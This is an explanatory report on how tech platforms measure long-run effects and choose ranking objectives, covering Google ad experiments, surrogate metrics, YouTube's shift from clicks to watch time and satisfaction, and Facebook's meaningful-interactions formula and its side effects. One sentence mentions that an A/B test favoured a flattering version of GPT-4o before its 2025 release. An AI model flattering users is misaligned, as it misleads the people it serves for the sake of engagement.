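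The other method gives results while the experiment is running. Each day, Google also shows the extra advertisements to a new random sample of users who otherwise see the usual number. That day, the new sample and the long-running group see the same kind of page, but only the long-running group has had weeks to get used to it. The difference between their click rates measures how much the long-running group has learned so far.

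Google followed this gap for ten changes to its advertising system. In each case it levelled off along a curve of roughly this form:

learned change after t days = L × (1 − e^(−kt))

Here L is the final change in people's willingness to click, and k is how fast they learn. The same k worked reasonably well for all ten changes, while L depended on the quality of the advertisements people had seen. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) measured quality by how relevant an advertisement was and how good the page it linked to was. Google can measure both within days, so it could predict L without waiting months, and it built these predictions into an overall evaluation criterion for later tests.

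The prediction model was based on very few data points, because each one required a study of about three months. Several of the studies also tested similar changes, which can make a model look more accurate than it is. To limit this risk, the team chose simple models that people could interpret. These models worked for a fairly wide range of changes to the advertising system, but the effects of changes to the page's appearance were much harder to predict.

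In 2011, the results led Google to begin giving more weight to people's satisfaction after a click when it ranked advertisements. They also led it to cut the number of advertisements in mobile search by about 50% over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues report was good for both users and the business. A short test would probably have favoured keeping the advertisements.

The size of the effect varies between services. LinkedIn used the same design on its feed, with about a million members in each long-running group. It varied the minimum gap between advertisements, normally six, from three to nine while keeping their quality the same. *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) reports that members learned to click less when they saw more advertisements. But over the first three months, this learned effect was much smaller than the immediate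 effect, so showing more advertisements generally still raised revenue. Most of the learned effects were still growing, especially among members who rarely visited, so the final effect may be larger.

People don't always want fewer advertisements. Sahni and Zhang (2020) studied an experiment with 3.3 million participants in which a search engine made advertisements less prominent for some of them. People's behaviour suggested that they preferred the version with more prominent advertising. Newer websites advertise more, so advertisements may help people find sites that the ranker doesn't yet rank highly. This fits Google's finding that the quality of advertisements matters, and it suggests that a search engine can make advertisements either too prominent or not prominent enough.

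### How often early results reverse

The results of short tests seem to reverse only rarely. Kohavi and colleagues looked through Microsoft's experiments and found no statistically significant result that later became significant in the opposite direction because users had adapted. Netflix reviewed 200 tests and found that the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months in 95% of them. The Bing bug is consistent with this. The number of queries was the wrong metric from the first day and didn't rise and then fall during the test, so measuring it for longer might not have helped.

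In *Evaluating for the long term*, experts agreed that reversals are uncommon but named three areas where the risk is higher: changes to content quality, aggressive charging in games, and some price tests. For example, when Facebook began sending people only the notifications most relevant to them, time spent on Facebook fell at first but was higher than in the comparison group after a year. YouTube saw a similar delayed recovery in watch time after demoting sensational videos. The experts thought chatbot developers might also have trouble predicting long-run effects, and a favourable A/B test did precede OpenAI's release of a flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025.

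It is uncertain how rare reversals are, because companies run few long experiments and don't choose them at random. A team usually stops a test early if the first results are very bad, so it never learns whether the change would have turned out well.

### Newer ways to predict long-run effects

Google's model for advertisements is an early surrogate index, a prediction of a long-run outcome from short-run metrics. For example, a company might use records of past users to learn how clicks and visits in the first week relate to retention after six months. In a new test, it would then predict each user's retention from their first-week clicks and visits and compare the two groups' average predictions.

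*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) sets out the two assumptions behind this method. Surrogacy means that once the short-run metrics are known, knowing which version a person received doesn't improve the prediction of the long-run outcome. Comparability means that the relationship between short-run and long-run outcomes is the same in the old data and the new test. The Bing bug shows how surrogacy can fail. In ordinary data, people who make many queries may be loyal users, so a model could learn that more queries mean better retention. That model would have predicted better retention from the bug, even though the bug raised queries by making searches fail.

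The differences between active and less active users make ordinary records unreliable for choosing ranking weights, and they can also distort a surrogate index. Researchers at Pandora checked several methods that rely on such records against a 21-month advertising experiment. The methods often gave biased answers and sometimes got the direction of the effect wrong. The experts at the workshop therefore preferred to learn surrogates from past experiments, though few companies have enough long ones. They also found that a complicated index often predicts a long-term metric, such as visits in six months, no better than the short-run version of that metric, such as visits this week.

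Some recent methods correct the predictions as real outcomes come in. Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, gives the example of a streaming service that wants to know how a change affects retention after 90 days. People join the test over twelve weeks, so after four months the service knows the outcome for about a third of them. A method called PPI++ then estimates the effect as

E(known) + λ × [P(everyone) − P(known)]

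E(known) is the measured effect among people whose outcomes are known. P is the predicted effect, first for everyone and then for those same people, and λ sets how much the predictions count. If the measured effect is 1.0 percentage point, the two predictions are 1.2 and 1.4, and λ is 0.5, the estimate is 0.9. If the prediction model overstates both effects by the same amount, the errors cancel and the estimate doesn't change.

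Chen compared seven methods in simulations and on public data. In an email marketing experiment with 64,000 customers, the surrogate index was off by about 25%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 7% of the time. A statistical check designed to catch such errors flagged a problem in only 11% of trials. Chen recommends PPI++ as the main analysis when the people with known outcomes are similar to the rest, with the surrogate index as a secondary check. But PPI++ needs some real outcomes, so it can't work in a two-week test of an effect that takes two years to appear.

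A related problem arises when a company can measure its real goal during the test, but only imprecisely, as with sessions per user at Bing. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, proposes a weighted sum of the estimated effects on a sensitive proxy and on the real goal. The proxy gets more weight if it has tracked the goal well in past experiments, and less as the test gets larger. In Chou's main simulation, the proxy gets about 93% of the weight when each group has 1,000 users and about 11% when each has 20,000, although these shares also depend on the units of the two metrics. A company can run many small experiments if its proxy is good, but should run fewer, larger ones if the proxy is poor. Chou has applied the method at Netflix.

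## YouTube: from clicks to watch time to satisfaction

In early 2011, YouTube optimized its recommendations for clicks. It has since switched first to the time people spend watching and then to how satisfied they say they are. Nearly all the published figures on these changes come from YouTube itself.

### From clicks to watch time

Cristos Goodrow, who took charge of search and recommendations at YouTube in 2011, described the problem with clicks in Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015). Someone looking for footage of a fight would click on a picture of a punch and find a man in his living room talking about the fight. They would try another video, then another, and YouTube counted each click as a success, much as Bing's bug turned failed searches into extra queries.

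Some creators, whom viewers called the "Reply Girls", exploited ranking by clicks. They drew clicks to irrelevant videos and got those videos into the list of suggestions. Goodrow told WNYC Studios that ranking by clicks was like asking a salesperson which camera most people buy, when it would be better to hear from customers how much they liked theirs. Hearing from customers is more like a survey than like measuring watch time, but YouTube could measure watch time for every viewer.

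On March 15, 2012, YouTube made watch time the main factor in its recommendations. Views fell by about 20% in a day. Creators phoned to say the site was broken, and one told Goodrow he could no longer pay his mortgage. But the number of visitors held steady, and watch time rose. By May, average watch time had reached four minutes, up from one minute a year earlier, though that year-long comparison also includes the effects of other changes to the site.

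The new system counted the next video a person watched and the ones they watched after it. YouTube therefore warned creators in 2012 that shortening a video to get more people to finish it would not help them, and that padding one could backfire.

The change reduced views on YouTube, but it probably didn't reduce revenue for long, because people who watch for longer see more advertisements. It is less clear that the change brought people back more often. Cunningham and colleagues write that retention rose in the long run, citing a 2021 post by Goodrow on YouTube's blog. But in that post Goodrow mentions only the drop in views, and in 2015 Goodrow said that as many people were visiting as before.

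### Predicting what viewers would say

People also spend time on videos they later regret. In the 2021 post on YouTube's blog, Goodrow admits to staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. Participants in Mozilla's research described watching "guilty pleasures" and clickbait that they didn't want YouTube to recommend again. Bergen and Shaw (2019) report in *YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’* that critics inside and outside the company said watch time rewarded outlandish and offensive videos. A spokeswoman told them that YouTube had changed its recommender in 2016 to focus on satisfaction.

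To measure satisfaction, YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars. It counts the time they spent watching as "valued watchtime" only if they give four or five. Most viewings produce no rating, so YouTube trained a model to predict the rating each viewer would have given. It checks the predictions against real ratings that it kept out of the training data.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that someone will watch a video about a celebrity feud for 10 minutes, with a 40% chance of giving it at least four stars. They will watch a cooking lesson for 6 minutes, with a 90% chance of giving it at least four stars. The feud video ranks higher by watch time, but the lesson ranks higher by expected valued watchtime, at 5.4 minutes (6 × 0.9) compared with 4 (10 × 0.4).

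YouTube also counts likes and shares, but not equally for everyone. If a person shares even the videos they rate one star, YouTube gives their shares little weight.

YouTube has published no figure comparable to the 20% drop in views, so the short-run loss from the move to satisfaction is unknown. The move was also gradual. Bergen and Shaw reported in April 2019 that YouTube had a newer internal metric, "quality watch time", which influenced search results, advertising and payments to creators, but that the company had not yet decided how to calculate it.

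### The 2019 ranking system

*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) is the first detailed account of how YouTube balanced engagement and satisfaction. It covers the list of suggestions beside a video and describes a neural network that makes several predictions for each of a few hundred candidates. The network's engagement objectives include clicks and time spent watching, and its satisfaction objectives include likes, dismissals and ratings.

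One network can make many predictions from the same lower layers, which condense the data on the viewer and the video into a summary. But if the predictions have little in common, a summary that suits one may not suit another. For instance, a lurid thumbnail might help predict clicks but be of little use in predicting ratings.

YouTube replaced the single summary with several, each produced by a small network called an expert. Every prediction task also has a gate, which sets how much of each expert's output the task uses:

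input for task k = gₖ₁(x)·f₁(x) + gₖ₂(x)·f₂(x) + … + gₖₙ(x)·fₙ(x)

Here x is the data on the viewer and the video, each f is one expert's output, and the g values are task k's shares, which add up to 1. The network learns the shares in training, and they can vary from one video to the next. At YouTube, the satisfaction tasks relied heavily on a few experts, while some engagement tasks used several of the same experts.

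In live tests, Zhao and colleagues measured engagement as time spent watching recommended videos, and satisfaction as ratings in surveys. They compared each version with a small network that had shared layers and no experts:

| Version | Multiplications per prediction | Engagement | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four experts | 3.7 million | +0.20% | +1.22% |
| Larger network, no experts | 6.1 million | +0.10% | +1.89% |
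| Eight experts | 6.1 million | +0.45% | +3.07% |

More than half of the 3.07% gain in satisfaction could have come from size alone, since the larger network without experts gained 1.89%. All three versions improved both metrics. Changing the weights in a value formula usually helps one goal and hurts another, whereas better predictions can help both.

The training data had a different flaw. People tend to click on whatever is at the top of a list, so a model trained on clicks learns to favour the videos that the previous model put there. To correct for this position bias, Zhao and colleagues added a small side network that receives the video's position and the type of device. In training, the system adds its output to the main network's:

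P(click) = 1 / (1 + e^−(interest + position effect))

For example, suppose 27% of people click on a video at the top of the list and 18% click on another further down. If the top position adds 1 to the sum and the lower one adds nothing, the videos' interest scores are −2 and −1.5, respectively. Without the position effect, their chances of a click are 12% and 18%, so the second video should rank higher. The system leaves out the position effect when it ranks videos for users.

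This correction raised engagement by 0.24%. Using position as an ordinary input to the main network lowered engagement by 0.07%, and training the network to ignore position raised it by 0.01%. Zhao and colleagues report no satisfaction results for these tests.

The last step combines the predictions by weighted multiplication, using weights that engineers tuned by hand for both engagement and satisfaction. The paper doesn't print the formula, but a weighted product usually raises each prediction p to a power w:

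score = p₁^w₁ × p₂^w₂ × … × pₘ^wₘ

Multiplying scores can put a balanced option first when no weighted sum would. The three answers in the earlier example scored (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45). If both powers are 0.5, the first two get a product of 0 and the balanced one gets 0.45, so it ranks first. But one very low prediction can give a low overall score to a video that does well on everything else.

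Mozilla disputes YouTube's claim to optimize for satisfaction. It cites the 2019 paper to argue that YouTube still puts engagement ahead of people's well-being. The paper lists both engagement and satisfaction objectives but doesn't give their relative weights, so it can't show which YouTube prioritizes.

### A learned formula

YouTube later replaced the formula itself with a small neural network of roughly 10,000 parameters. Wu, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, trained it to turn predictions of behaviour into a ranking that maximizes long-term satisfaction. They assume that a person looks down the list and, at each video, clicks, leaves or moves on to the next. With a single objective, the best order then sorts the videos by

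P(click) / (P(click) + P(leave)) × lift

Lift is how much more future satisfaction YouTube expects if the person clicks on this video than if they leave the list. To see the effect of the first part, suppose two videos have equal lift. Of the people who reach one video, 10% click and 10% leave, which gives 10 / (10 + 10) = 0.5. For the other, 6% click and 2% leave, which gives 6 / (6 + 2) = 0.75. The video with 0.75 ranks higher, although fewer people click on it, because fewer people leave when they reach it, and those who stay might click on something further down.

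Lift accounts for the possibility that people who leave the list will return through the home page or a search. When Wu and colleagues set the value of leaving to zero, satisfaction from the list rose by 0.2%, but their overall measure of satisfaction fell by 0.46%. A team that judged the list only by its own results would have chosen the worse version.

On a metric of long-term satisfaction, the first version of the system beat the old formula by 0.21%, and modelling how people move down the list added 0.66%. But the experiments lasted only about a week.

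Wu and colleagues also had secondary objectives, which they don't name. With fixed weights, a change to the network's design shifted one of these objectives by 13.15%. The team then set a minimum for how closely the ranking score had to track each secondary objective, measured on a sample of videos that the system had moved to the top at random. The system now keeps recalculating the weights to meet these minimums while changing the main objective as little as possible. Under this method, the same design change shifted the secondary objective by only 1.46%. Engineers still choose the balance between goals, because they set the minimums using live experiments.

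### Tabloid-style and borderline videos

A ranker optimized for satisfaction will recommend a harmful video to the people who enjoy it. Bergen and Shaw cited Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accused of promoting white supremacy. Its five latest videos at the time had over 30 times more likes than dislikes. Ratings can also be unfairly low, as when many viewers clicked dislike on YouTube's own review of 2018 to protest its policies for creators.

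YouTube therefore also uses quality signals, which can override what viewers like. Goodrow told Tubefilter (2021) that satisfaction was the most important thing for the recommender "after responsibility".

In 2015, YouTube noticed tabloid-style videos on people's home pages and began demoting them. After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5%. By three months it had recovered and risen relative to a holdout, according to Cunningham and colleagues, who cite a 2018 book that quotes Goodrow. Goodrow's 2021 post reports a gain of 0.5% over two and a half months. The two accounts are compatible, but both depend on one executive and neither includes a margin of error. If they are right, a team that judged the change by watch time after three weeks would have reversed it.

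In January 2019, YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, and fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples included phony miracle cures and claims that the Earth is flat. The change affected less than 1% of videos. People could still find them by searching, and a channel's subscribers could still see them in their recommendations.

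Outside raters first evaluate videos using the same public guidelines as Google's search raters, according to YouTube's *External evaluators and recommendations*. They consider whether a video is inaccurate, deceptive, intolerant or potentially harmful. Each video gets up to nine opinions, and some subjects require experts, such as doctors for medical treatments, as YouTube explained in *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* in December 2019. YouTube then trains classifiers on the raters' consensus and uses them to check hundreds of thousands of hours of video a day. It demotes videos they classify as borderline. For news and information, it also promotes videos that score well for authoritativeness, which depends partly on the speaker's expertise and reputation.

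YouTube reported that these measures reduced US watch time of borderline and harmful videos by 70%, counting only recommendations from channels people didn't subscribe to. The figure compares four weeks in September and October 2019 with the start of the work that January. The comparison had no control group, and YouTube decided which videos counted as borderline or harmful.

The 70% figure also overstates the fall in total viewing, because people reach these videos in other ways. For a hypothetical example, if such recommendations had supplied 40% of borderline watch time, a 70% cut would have reduced the total by 28%. By March 2021, YouTube had extended the measures to every market where it operates, and it aimed to keep views from such recommendations below 0.5%.

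Goodrow also argued in 2021 that borderline videos aren't especially engaging, since flat-Earth videos get far fewer views on average than videos that say the Earth is round. This is weak evidence, because YouTube had by then been demoting flat-Earth videos for two years. Cunningham and colleagues point out that once quality scores affect what people see, we can't tell from the videos they have seen how quality and engagement are related.

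### What outside audits found

Researchers outside YouTube often study its recommendations with automated accounts called sock puppets, which watch chosen videos and record what YouTube suggests next. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2024) summarizes earlier audits, many of them about conspiracy theories and extreme politics. An account that keeps watching videos on such a topic keeps getting them as recommendations, sometimes more than before. But the topic rarely fills more than half the list, and search results don't adapt in this way. In one audit, watching videos that debunk conspiracy theories led YouTube to recommend fewer conspiracy videos.

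Sock puppets show how YouTube responds to a one-sided viewing history, but not how many people have one or whether recommendations led them to it. They also can't be used to check the 70% figure, because it concerns what real people watched. Goodrow's post cites recent studies which concluded that people's political viewing on YouTube mostly reflects their own preferences.

Liu and colleagues ran their own audit in August 2022 to test whether people can remove unwanted recommendations. Each account watched 40 videos on one topic, such as the alt-right or criticism of religion, and then applied one removal method 40 times. Clicking "Not interested" on recommended videos worked best, removing 88% of the topic's recommendations from the home page on average. No method had much effect on the suggestions beside a video. In a survey of 300 American adults who use YouTube, 44% didn't know the button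 existed. Those who had used it rated its effectiveness at 3.42 out of 5.

An earlier Mozilla study used a browser extension to test the buttons with real people. "Don't recommend channel" worked best in that study, and participants generally found YouTube's controls ineffective. The contrast with the 88% may be partly because a sock puppet clicks "Not interested" whenever the topic appears and never goes back to watch more, while a person may click once and later watch something similar. Cunningham and colleagues report that, on most platforms, at most a few percent of users adjust such controls, so even an effective button gives the ranker little information about most people.

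### YouTube's objectives in 2025 and 2026

YouTube still describes satisfaction as a central goal. In 2025, Search Engine Journal, a trade news site, quoted Todd Beaupré of YouTube as saying that the company tries to understand how viewers feel as well as what they do. Click-through rate and watch time still count alongside surveys. For news, personal finance, medicine and science, YouTube said it favoured high-quality sources. The company also still publicly cites engagement as a measure of success. In September 2026, Beaupré said that a new desktop home page with larger thumbnails had increased engagement with long videos, although it showed fewer videos at once (Southern, 2026, *YouTube Says Bigger Thumbnails Drove More Long-Form Views*).

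YouTube has also rebuilt part of its pipeline on Gemini, Google's family of language models. Tandon (2025) explained the method in a talk, *Teaching Gemini to Speak YouTube*. YouTube's software condenses each video's title, transcript, sound and images into a short code, so that similar videos have similar codes. Engineers then train Gemini to connect the codes with English and to fill in missing videos in people's watch histories. Given a person's details and recent viewing, the model generates the codes of videos to recommend.

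For someone watching highlights of a men's Olympic race, the older system suggested more men's races, while the new model found related women's races. Engineers had to cut the cost of running it by more than 95% before launching it. By the time of the talk, YouTube was using the model for retrieval and still experimenting with it for ranking. Tandon declined to share metrics.

The training task that Tandon described rewards the model for predicting what people watched, whether or not they were glad they watched it. Retrieval may therefore still favour engagement, even if the ranker is optimised for satisfaction.

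Tandon expects that people will eventually be able to describe what they want to the recommender in ordinary language. Training a model for this involves a trade-off, because the more the engineers trained it on video codes, the worse it became at English.

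## Facebook's 2018 change to reward meaningful interactions

Facebook, like YouTube, based its ranking partly on surveys. Before overhauling its News Feed in January 2018, it asked users about kinds of interaction, such as comments and shares, rather than about particular posts. It then assigned points to each kind and ranked posts to encourage high-scoring interactions. Much of what outsiders know about the results comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed in 2021.

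### Two motives

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, presented the change as a sacrifice for people's well-being. He cited research suggesting that interacting with others was better for them than passively watching videos, and he said he expected users to spend less time on Facebook.

Facebook was also responding to a drop in use. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen during 2017, and for years people had been writing fewer posts about their own lives. In their Wall Street Journal investigation, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz report that some inside the company feared people would eventually stop using Facebook. An employee gave both reasons in a training video, saying that Facebook had an ethical duty not to turn people into zombies with too much video, and that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

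Facebook's teams never fully worked out why interaction had declined, though they suspected that professional videos were part of the problem. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, describes a May 2018 presentation in which one employee argued that ranking itself discouraged personal posts. In the employee's view, a ranked feed rarely shows people the posts of distant acquaintances, so accepting another friend request has almost no downside, and being someone's "friend" comes to mean less. Colleagues disagreed, but if the employee was right, changing the ranking weights would not remove the cause of the decline.

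### The point system

Facebook built the first version of its new metric, "meaningful social interactions", in just over a month. According to Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, the team chose the weights by surveying more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. People cared more about whom they interacted with than how. Many put little value on having a post reshared, because they saw resharing as an exchange between the sharer and the sharer's friends.

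The team also looked at experiments in which some posts received slightly more likes and others slightly more comments. It used the results to predict how many more posts people would write after each kind of feedback. The weights therefore depended partly on what people found meaningful and partly on what kept them posting.

For the first half of 2018, the points were:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
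| Like | 1 |
| Reaction, such as "love" or "angry", or a reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment counted as significant if it had at least five tokens, which are roughly words. A message or reshare also counted if it included a photo or video. (Hagey and Horwitz report 30 points for an event reply; the two accounts agree on the other values.) Facebook then multiplied the total by a number based on how close the people interacting were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

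Two invented posts show how this worked. One is a friend's photo of a new puppy, and the other is a news site's post about immigration that strangers argue about. The example assumes a multiplier of 1 for friends.

| | Puppy photo | Immigration post |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 40 × 1 = 40 | 20 × 1 = 20 |
| Reactions | 6 × 5 = 30 | 30 × 5 = 150 |
| Plain reshares | 0 | 10 × 5 = 50 |
| Significant comments | 4 × 30 = 120 | 40 × 30 = 1,200 |
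| Closeness | × 1 | × 0.3 |
| Score | 190 | 426 |

The argument scores higher even though interactions between strangers count for much less, and 360 of its 426 points come from comments. It would score the same if the commenters were thanking one another. Jenna Burrell of Data & Society, a research organization, pointed out to Metz that the internal account of the survey didn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments.

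Facebook ranked posts by predicted interactions and also made the interactions metric the News Feed team's goal. Managers later used the same metric to decide which changes to launch. This left Facebook with few independent checks, because if the ranker promoted arguments and people argued more, the team's metric went up.

### What happened to users

By most of Facebook's metrics, the change worked. In tests in August 2018, people spent less time on the platform, as Zuckerberg had predicted, while comments fell more slowly than before and the number of daily users mostly improved. People also found posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. However, Metz cites an internal note from November 2019 reporting that time spent looking at News Feed went up, along with revenue. Both accounts could be right if people spent more time in the feed and less on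 the rest of Facebook, but neither explains the difference.

Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018 and found that many thought their feeds had become worse. Hagey and Horwitz give no figure for the decline, so it is hard to compare with the gain in daily users.

The results also varied by country. In April 2018, Facebook found that the new metric was reducing the number of daily Android users in India. It could make up the loss there by relying less on the metric and recommending more videos. By the end of September, it was using a similar mixture in 11 countries. By early 2019, after about a year of using the metric, the ranking team had concluded that optimizing for meaningful interactions no longer increased the number of sessions.

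A Facebook spokeswoman told Metz that the change was not a "sea change", because the ranker had already counted likes, comments and shares. She also said the company had run three tests on a subset of users before the launch, with the new metric at different strengths.

### How publishers and parties adapted

Tests like these compare two ways of ranking the same pool of posts. While only a small group of users has the new formula, publishers have little reason to change what they write. After the launch, they can see which posts do well and produce more like them. Both groups in any later A/B test then get posts from this changed pool, so the test misses the effect however long it runs.

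Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, described the problem in an email to Facebook in fall 2018. A post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's articles on self-care and animals had trouble reaching people. Peretti wrote that staff felt pressure to make bad content or see their work underperform.

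BuzzFeed had a reason to complain, since its traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018. But a Facebook researcher found supporting evidence that November. When posts linking to BuzzFeed had more negative comments, more people clicked on the links, and the same was true of 13 other popular publishers and websites. A publisher that provoked its readers could therefore gain both the points for comments and extra visits.

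Political parties reported similar incentives. In April 2019, two Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had shifted from an even split of positive and negative to 80% negative because of the new formula. Parties in Spain said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

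Such a shift adds to the effect of ranking. Suppose a party publishes ten posts a week, and the ranker gives each negative post 6,000 views and each positive one 2,000. With five of each, negative posts get 75% of the party's views. If the party switches to eight negative posts and two positive ones, negative posts get 92%, even though the ranker has not changed.

The Polish figure is one unnamed party's estimate of its own behaviour, and the party had an interest in blaming Facebook. It is therefore better evidence that campaigners believed the formula rewarded attacks than of how much the formula changed politics. National figures don't isolate the formula's effect either. Constella Intelligence, a security company, found that insults and threats on Spanish public pages about politics and society rose by 43% in the 15 months after clashes over Catalan separatism in late 2017, but the clashes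 alone could explain the rise.

Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions and that some partisan divisions had been growing since long before Facebook existed. He was answering a broader charge than the parties' claim that the formula had changed what they posted.

### Points from further down the chain

Facebook's researchers traced part of the problem to reshares, which they found were unusually likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and violent content. The formula rewarded reshares directly. It also included a term called "downstream MSI" (short for "meaningful social interactions"), which raised a post's score if people were likely to comment on it or share it as it passed down a chain of reshares.

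In simplified form, the score of a post for one user becomes

score = expected points from this user + P(this user reshares) × expected points from people further down

Suppose Facebook is choosing whether to show a user called Ben a recipe or a rumour first. The recipe is expected to earn 4 points from Ben. He has a 1% chance of resharing it, and a reshare would earn 20 more points from other people, so the recipe scores 4 + 0.01 × 20 = 4.2. The rumour is expected to earn only 3 points from Ben, but he has a 10% chance of resharing it, and a reshare would earn 50 points from other people, so it scores 3 + 0.10 × 50 = 8. Ben therefore sees the rumour first, although he would see the recipe first if the score left out the downstream term.

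Early tests showed that weakening this term for posts about health and "civic" matters, such as politics, reduced the spread of false content. Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on false and divisive content, then proposed to Zuckerberg that the company extend it to other posts. In an April 2020 memo, she reported that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but did not think Facebook could apply it broadly. She wrote, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

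Facebook introduced meaningful interactions as a proxy for well-being, but the measure became a guardrail metric that could block a change to reduce false content.

Limiting the fix to civic and health posts also meant relying on software to recognize them. Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal note, explains that the civic classifier missed many such posts in countries at risk of violence. The team planned a one-month test on 4% of users in most of the highest-risk countries, excluding the United States. One group would have no downstream term for any post, and two others would have different limits on reshares. The team considered measures like these easier to defend than judgements on individual posts, because they applied regardless of what a post said. In Sri Lanka and Ethiopia, Facebook had already reduced the distribution of posts at least two reshares from the original,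 and an employee reported that this had reduced inflammatory content.

Zuckerberg's condition may have been too strict. Cunningham and colleagues report that users in the Facebook holdout with fewer quality signals were more active than others after a month but less active after two years. Adding such signals therefore probably reduces activity at first, so a company that refuses any early loss will reject some changes that would have increased it later. However, the holdout mostly tested other kinds of protection, so activity might not have recovered in the same way after a cut to downstream points.

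### The angry reaction

In the 2018 formula, "angry", "love" and "sad" reactions each earned five times as many points as a like. Facebook reasoned that choosing an emoji took more effort than tapping the like button and so showed a stronger response. One employee asked whether the extra weight would fill the feed with more controversial posts than agreeable ones. According to Nieman Lab (2021), Facebook's data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news.

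All reactions still had equal weight in December 2019. Facebook then cut "angry" to 1.5 points, and in July 2020 its staff proposed a further cut. They asked the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public, and chose 0. The company planned to make the change around October 1, 2020, and also to stop counting deleted comments and single-character comments. By then, other reactions were worth up to 2 points, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*.

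After Facebook set the weight to zero, its data scientists found that people saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence. Activity on Facebook did not change. The old weight was not on the Pareto frontier for these goals, since the company could reduce harmful content without losing activity. Staff had debated the trade-off for almost three years, but it seems not to have existed for this weight.

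The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected to the idea that Facebook had rewarded anger. It argued that all the emoji reactions had received the same bonus, and that "love" did far more to promote posts because people used it 25 to 30 times as often as "angry". The bonus was indeed the same, so Facebook had not singled anger out. But the greater use of "love" matters less than it seems to, because a hundred angry reactions added 500 points to a post however many "love" reactions other posts received, and those points could lift it above its rivals.

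### Why demotions failed against the highest scores

Facebook also tried to correct the ranking after scoring posts. If its software classified a post as probably harmful, the company cut the post's score by 50% to 90%. This worked for most posts, but scores had no upper limit. The average post had a few hundred points, while a few had a billion or more.

Compare two harmful posts with an ordinary post that has 300 points:

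| | Original score | After a 50% cut | After a 90% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical harmful post | 400 | 200 | 40 |
| Extremely popular harmful post | 1,000,000,000 | 500,000,000 | 100,000,000 |

Either cut puts the typical harmful post below the ordinary one, but the popular post stays far ahead. A 90% cut brings a post below 300 points only if it started with fewer than 3,000, and Facebook would have to cut the popular post's score by more than 99.99997% to bring it that low. The demotions were therefore weakest for the posts likely to reach the most people. One employee wrote, "Scary thought: civic demotions not working."

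Other multipliers in the formula made the problem worse. Facebook gave live videos up to 600 times the weight of other posts, so a live video with the full bonus still scored 60 times as much as an otherwise identical post, even after a 90% cut. After the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, the company capped the multiplier at 60, which would reduce that advantage to six times. A constraint, such as a maximum score for any post judged harmful, would have solved the problem more directly.

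### The 2020 election experiments

One possible remedy for the problems caused by ranking by engagement is to show the newest posts first. Academic researchers and Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, tested this during the 2020 US election. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave randomly chosen volunteers a chronological feed from September 24 to December 23 and compared them with volunteers who kept the normal one. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023).

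People with the chronological feed spent an average of 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. On Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while uncivil content fell by almost half. Iyer (2023) also reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that the share of content from like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1%. But the researchers found no significant change in political polarization, election knowledge or political participation.

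The experiment compared a chronological feed with everything in Facebook's ranker at the time, so it can't show what the engagement predictions did on their own. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, the ranker also used quality signals. Untrustworthy content may have risen in the chronological feed because it lacked those signals, rather than because ranking by engagement protects people from such content.

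The ranker was also unusual during those months because Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the feed around the election, some of them to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes, as Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* In a separate set of Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after election day. They argue that the temporary changes may explain a considerable part of the original result.

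The original study found that the share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in the normal feed than in the chronological one, or 59.1% as high. If emergency measures had cut the normal feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment, then without them it would have been about 78% as high (59.1 ÷ 0.76), which is still about 22% lower than in the chronological feed. This estimate is rough because the two studies defined untrustworthy sources differently. It may overstate the measures' effect, since they covered only part of the experiment, or understate it, since a surge of false claims after the election may have hidden some of that effect.

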